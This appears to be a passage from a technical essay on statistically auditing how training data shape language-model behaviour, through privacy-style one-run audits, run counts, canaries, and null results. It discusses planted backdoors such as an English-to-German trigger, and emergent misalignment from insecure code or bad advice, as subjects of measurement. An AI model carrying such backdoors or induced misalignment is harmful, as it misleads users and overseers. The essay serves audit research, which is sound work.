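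1. Choose 40 harmless quirks. One might be to recommend pears whenever someone asks for a snack, and another to mention a lighthouse in any story about the sea.
2. Write 100 example conversations for each quirk, along with a set of test questions and a scoring rule.
3. Toss a fair coin for each quirk. Heads puts all 100 of its conversations in the training data, and tails keeps them all out.
4. Train one model.
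5. Score each quirk by how much more often the new model shows it than the original model did. Guess "included" for the 20 highest scores and "excluded" for the rest.

Suppose 20 coins land heads, and the auditor guesses correctly for 18 of those quirks and for 18 of the other 20. That makes 36 correct guesses out of 40. By the one-run theorem, with δ at 0, the number of correct guesses is limited by a binomial distribution with p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The lower confidence limit for p is the value at which 36 or more correct guesses would occur exactly 5 percent of the time:

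P[Binomial(40, p) ≥ 36] = 0.05, so p = 0.7856

ε ≥ ln(0.7856 / 0.2144) = 1.30

One "record" in this audit is a quirk's whole dataset, because one coin decided all 100 conversations. By group privacy, the bound for a single conversation is only 0.013. With only 40 coins, the largest bound the audit can give is 2.55, which requires all 40 guesses to be correct. With 25 or fewer correct, the bound is zero.

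The coin tosses also make this a randomised experiment on behaviour. If the model shows 18 of the 20 included quirks and 2 of the 20 excluded ones, then training on a quirk's dataset raised the chance of the quirk by about 80 percentage points on average. A developer will probably find that figure more useful than the ε, but it requires the extra assumption that each dataset affects only its own quirk. If the lighthouse conversations also make the model mention pears, the bound on ε is still valid, but the 80 points no longer measure the effect of each dataset on its own quirk.

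Bordt and Pawelczyk found no such interference among nine of their experiments. They did not establish how many experiments a single run can hold, but they expect it could be many more than ten. They think their approach suits outcomes that are highly sensitive to small changes in the data, and an odd remark about lighthouses fits that description.

### Forty datasets for one trait

Now suppose all 40 datasets encourage flattery. The auditor tosses 40 coins as before and trains one model, but has only one outcome to measure, which is how much the model flatters people.

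Even a perfect measurement would be of little use. Suppose the auditor could work out from the amount of flattery that exactly 24 of the 40 datasets were included. Each dataset would then have a 60 percent chance of being one of the 24, and the auditor would have no way to tell them apart. The best strategy would be to guess "included" every time, which would be right for 24 datasets. Averaged over all possible coin flips, guessing the more common outcome for every dataset is right 56 percent of the time. Abstaining on some datasets doesn't help, because the auditor is equally unsure about all of them.

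With 1,000 datasets, the average accuracy falls to 51 percent. Keinan and colleagues proved that, as the number of datasets grows, accuracy approaches chance for any algorithm that reveals only a count, much as it does for XOR. In their adaptive audit, the auditor learns the answer after each guess and could be certain about the last few datasets if the count were exact. But a real flattery score also varies by chance, so it wouldn't give an exact count.

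The same difficulty appears if the researcher only wants to estimate effects. In the simplest model, the flattery score is a baseline plus the effects of the datasets used in training. One training run gives one equation, but there are 40 unknown effects. Asking the model another thousand questions makes the score more precise but doesn't add another equation.

### How many runs a disposition needs

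To measure the effect on a shared disposition, researchers have to randomise whole runs. They train n models with all 40 datasets and n without them, and compare the average amount of flattery. Let Δ be the effect they want to detect and σ the standard deviation between runs trained in the same way. For a test with a 5 percent false positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the standard formula is:

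n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Here 1.96 comes from the false positive rate and 0.84 from the chance of detection. If the datasets raise flattery by 4 percentage points and runs typically vary by 4 points, each group needs 16 models. If the effect is only 2 points, each group needs 63. (With so few runs, σ itself is uncertain, which adds about one model to each group.)

This is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU hours, so detecting an effect as large as the spread between runs would take 640,000 GPU hours, and detecting an effect half that size would take 2.5 million.

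Researchers also need several runs just to estimate σ, which can be large. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with several random seeds, and only two consistently became misaligned. For the other ten, a single run could easily have been misleading.

Even when the average effect is clear, the audit's lower bound on ε may be zero. Suppose Δ equals σ, the threshold is halfway between the two averages, and the counts are close to their expected values. About 11 of the 16 models trained on the datasets would then pass the flattery test, compared with 5 of the 16 others. After the usual correction at 95 percent confidence, the lower limit for the first rate is 0.41 and the upper limit for the second is 0.59, so the bound on ε is zero. The count uses only which side of the threshold each score falls on, and so discards the size of the score,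 which a comparison of averages uses.

To find out which of the 40 datasets matter, researchers could toss a coin for each dataset in every run to decide whether to include it. Each dataset would then be in about half of the models, so researchers could estimate all 40 effects from the same models. Zhang and colleagues used much the same method, with 400 models, to measure how much models memorised individual documents. This works if a few of the datasets have strong effects. But if all 40 contribute equally to a total effect of σ, each has an effect of σ/40, and detecting it would take about 25,000 models per group. The calculation also assumes that the effects add up, but they don't always.

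### Whether canaries represent natural data

Most audits measure the effect of data made up for the purpose. Canaries that look very different from the other training data often give the strongest signal. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data privately, explains that the model predicts such examples poorly, so they produce large, distinctive gradients whose effects other data don't easily undo. They are therefore useful in a privacy audit, which looks for the worst case, but a poor guide to ordinary records. *Unmasking the Secret Code* warns against treating its canary measurements as privacy guarantees for natural data.

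Artificial data may exaggerate effects on behaviour too. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on synthetic bad advice made models broadly misaligned. Human-written data did this only when the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent, or when the original model was already slightly misaligned. An auditor who plants machine-written examples of hostility may therefore overestimate how much hostility a model would pick up from real online arguments.

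One solution is to make canaries more natural. Mitchell and colleagues point out that canaries resembling users' data may better reassure those users that data like theirs is safe. They compromise by using model-written emails that are unusual enough to detect but still recognisable as emails. Because the emails are invented, auditors can also read them and repeat them in the training data without exposing anyone.

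Rossi and colleagues use hashes and similar strings that are already in the training data, so they don't need to plant canaries. They found tens of thousands of these strings in the Pile and Dolma, two large public collections, and argue that developers would struggle to filter them all out. Because the strings are random characters, how well a model memorises them is weak evidence of how well it memorises a patient's letter. It also provides no evidence of whether the model has become hostile.

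The best solution for behaviour is to randomise the natural data. A developer who suspects that a forum's threads make a chatbot hostile could train several models, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to include the threads. The result would apply directly to the data the developer cares about. But natural data probably have weaker effects than examples written to instil a trait, and halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

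### Choosing the behaviour in advance

An auditor who plants a number in the training data knows to test for that number, but one who plants bad advice has to decide which behaviours to measure. Emergent misalignment was unexpected, and an audit that checked only the quality of the model's code would have missed it.

Testing many behaviours and reporting whichever ones changed would produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 40 independent behaviours that the data did not affect, each with a 5 percent false positive rate, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will appear to have changed.

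Auditors can avoid this by searching for a difference in one set of models and testing for it in another. Jagielski and colleagues chose the threshold for their backdoor test this way. An auditor of behaviour could train a classifier to distinguish replies from models trained with and without the data, then apply it unchanged to new models. The post-processing property covers this classifier like any other test, so its success rate on the new models would give a valid bound. The auditor wouldn't have to name a behaviour to test for, but would still need to ask questions that elicit the change, and someone would have to read the replies to find out what had changed.

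### Other data and later training

A measured effect depends on the training process. Wang and colleagues found that the degree of misalignment depended on the fraction of bad advice in the data, and that further training on 200 benign examples completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, misalignment appeared only late in fine-tuning, after the models had almost finished learning the intended task. A developer who stopped earlier might have concluded that the same data were harmless.

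Auditors also can't safely predict how long a behaviour will last from how strong it is at first. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, using three mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different rates during further training on clean data. One initially weakened faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which mixtures last longest.

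Differential privacy doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee holds whatever else is in the dataset. An auditor of behaviour can at best make a narrower claim, about the effect of these documents in this corpus after this later training. To test that claim, the auditor has to plant the data in the developer's real training process and test the finished model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend putting canaries in the same run that produces the final model. If the canaries would make the product worse, *How to DP-fy Your Data* suggests training a second model with an identical set-up apart from the canaries.

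Later training that doesn't reuse the planted data is a form of post-processing, so it can't improve the best possible test's ability to separate the two groups of models. A lower bound measured on a finished chatbot therefore holds for its base model too, but the reverse is not necessarily true. Later training can still make a particular behaviour more common.

### Null results

A test that finds no effect may be too weak to detect one. For example, the white-square backdoor of Jagielski and colleagues missed nearly all the possible leakage. Mitchell and colleagues audited the same generated emails in two ways, and found much less leakage by counting pairs of adjacent tokens than by fine-tuning a second model on the emails. Jagielski and colleagues compare audits to cryptanalysis, where experts' failed attempts to break a cipher give some confidence in it, but nobody can anticipate every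 future attack.

The forty-quirk audit could easily miss a real effect. If each guess independently had a 60 percent chance of being correct, the auditor would have less than a one-in-three chance of getting the 26 correct guesses needed for a bound above zero.

Auditors should therefore report the smallest effect they could reliably have detected, as Speck and Shepard did for their invented pianist. They can also include a positive control, a behaviour planted at a known strength to check that the test works. An auditor who wants to rule out a 5-point rise in flattery could train a few extra models with enough flattering examples to cause a rise of about that size. If the test can't distinguish those models from ordinary ones, it can't rule out the same rise from the data under investigation.
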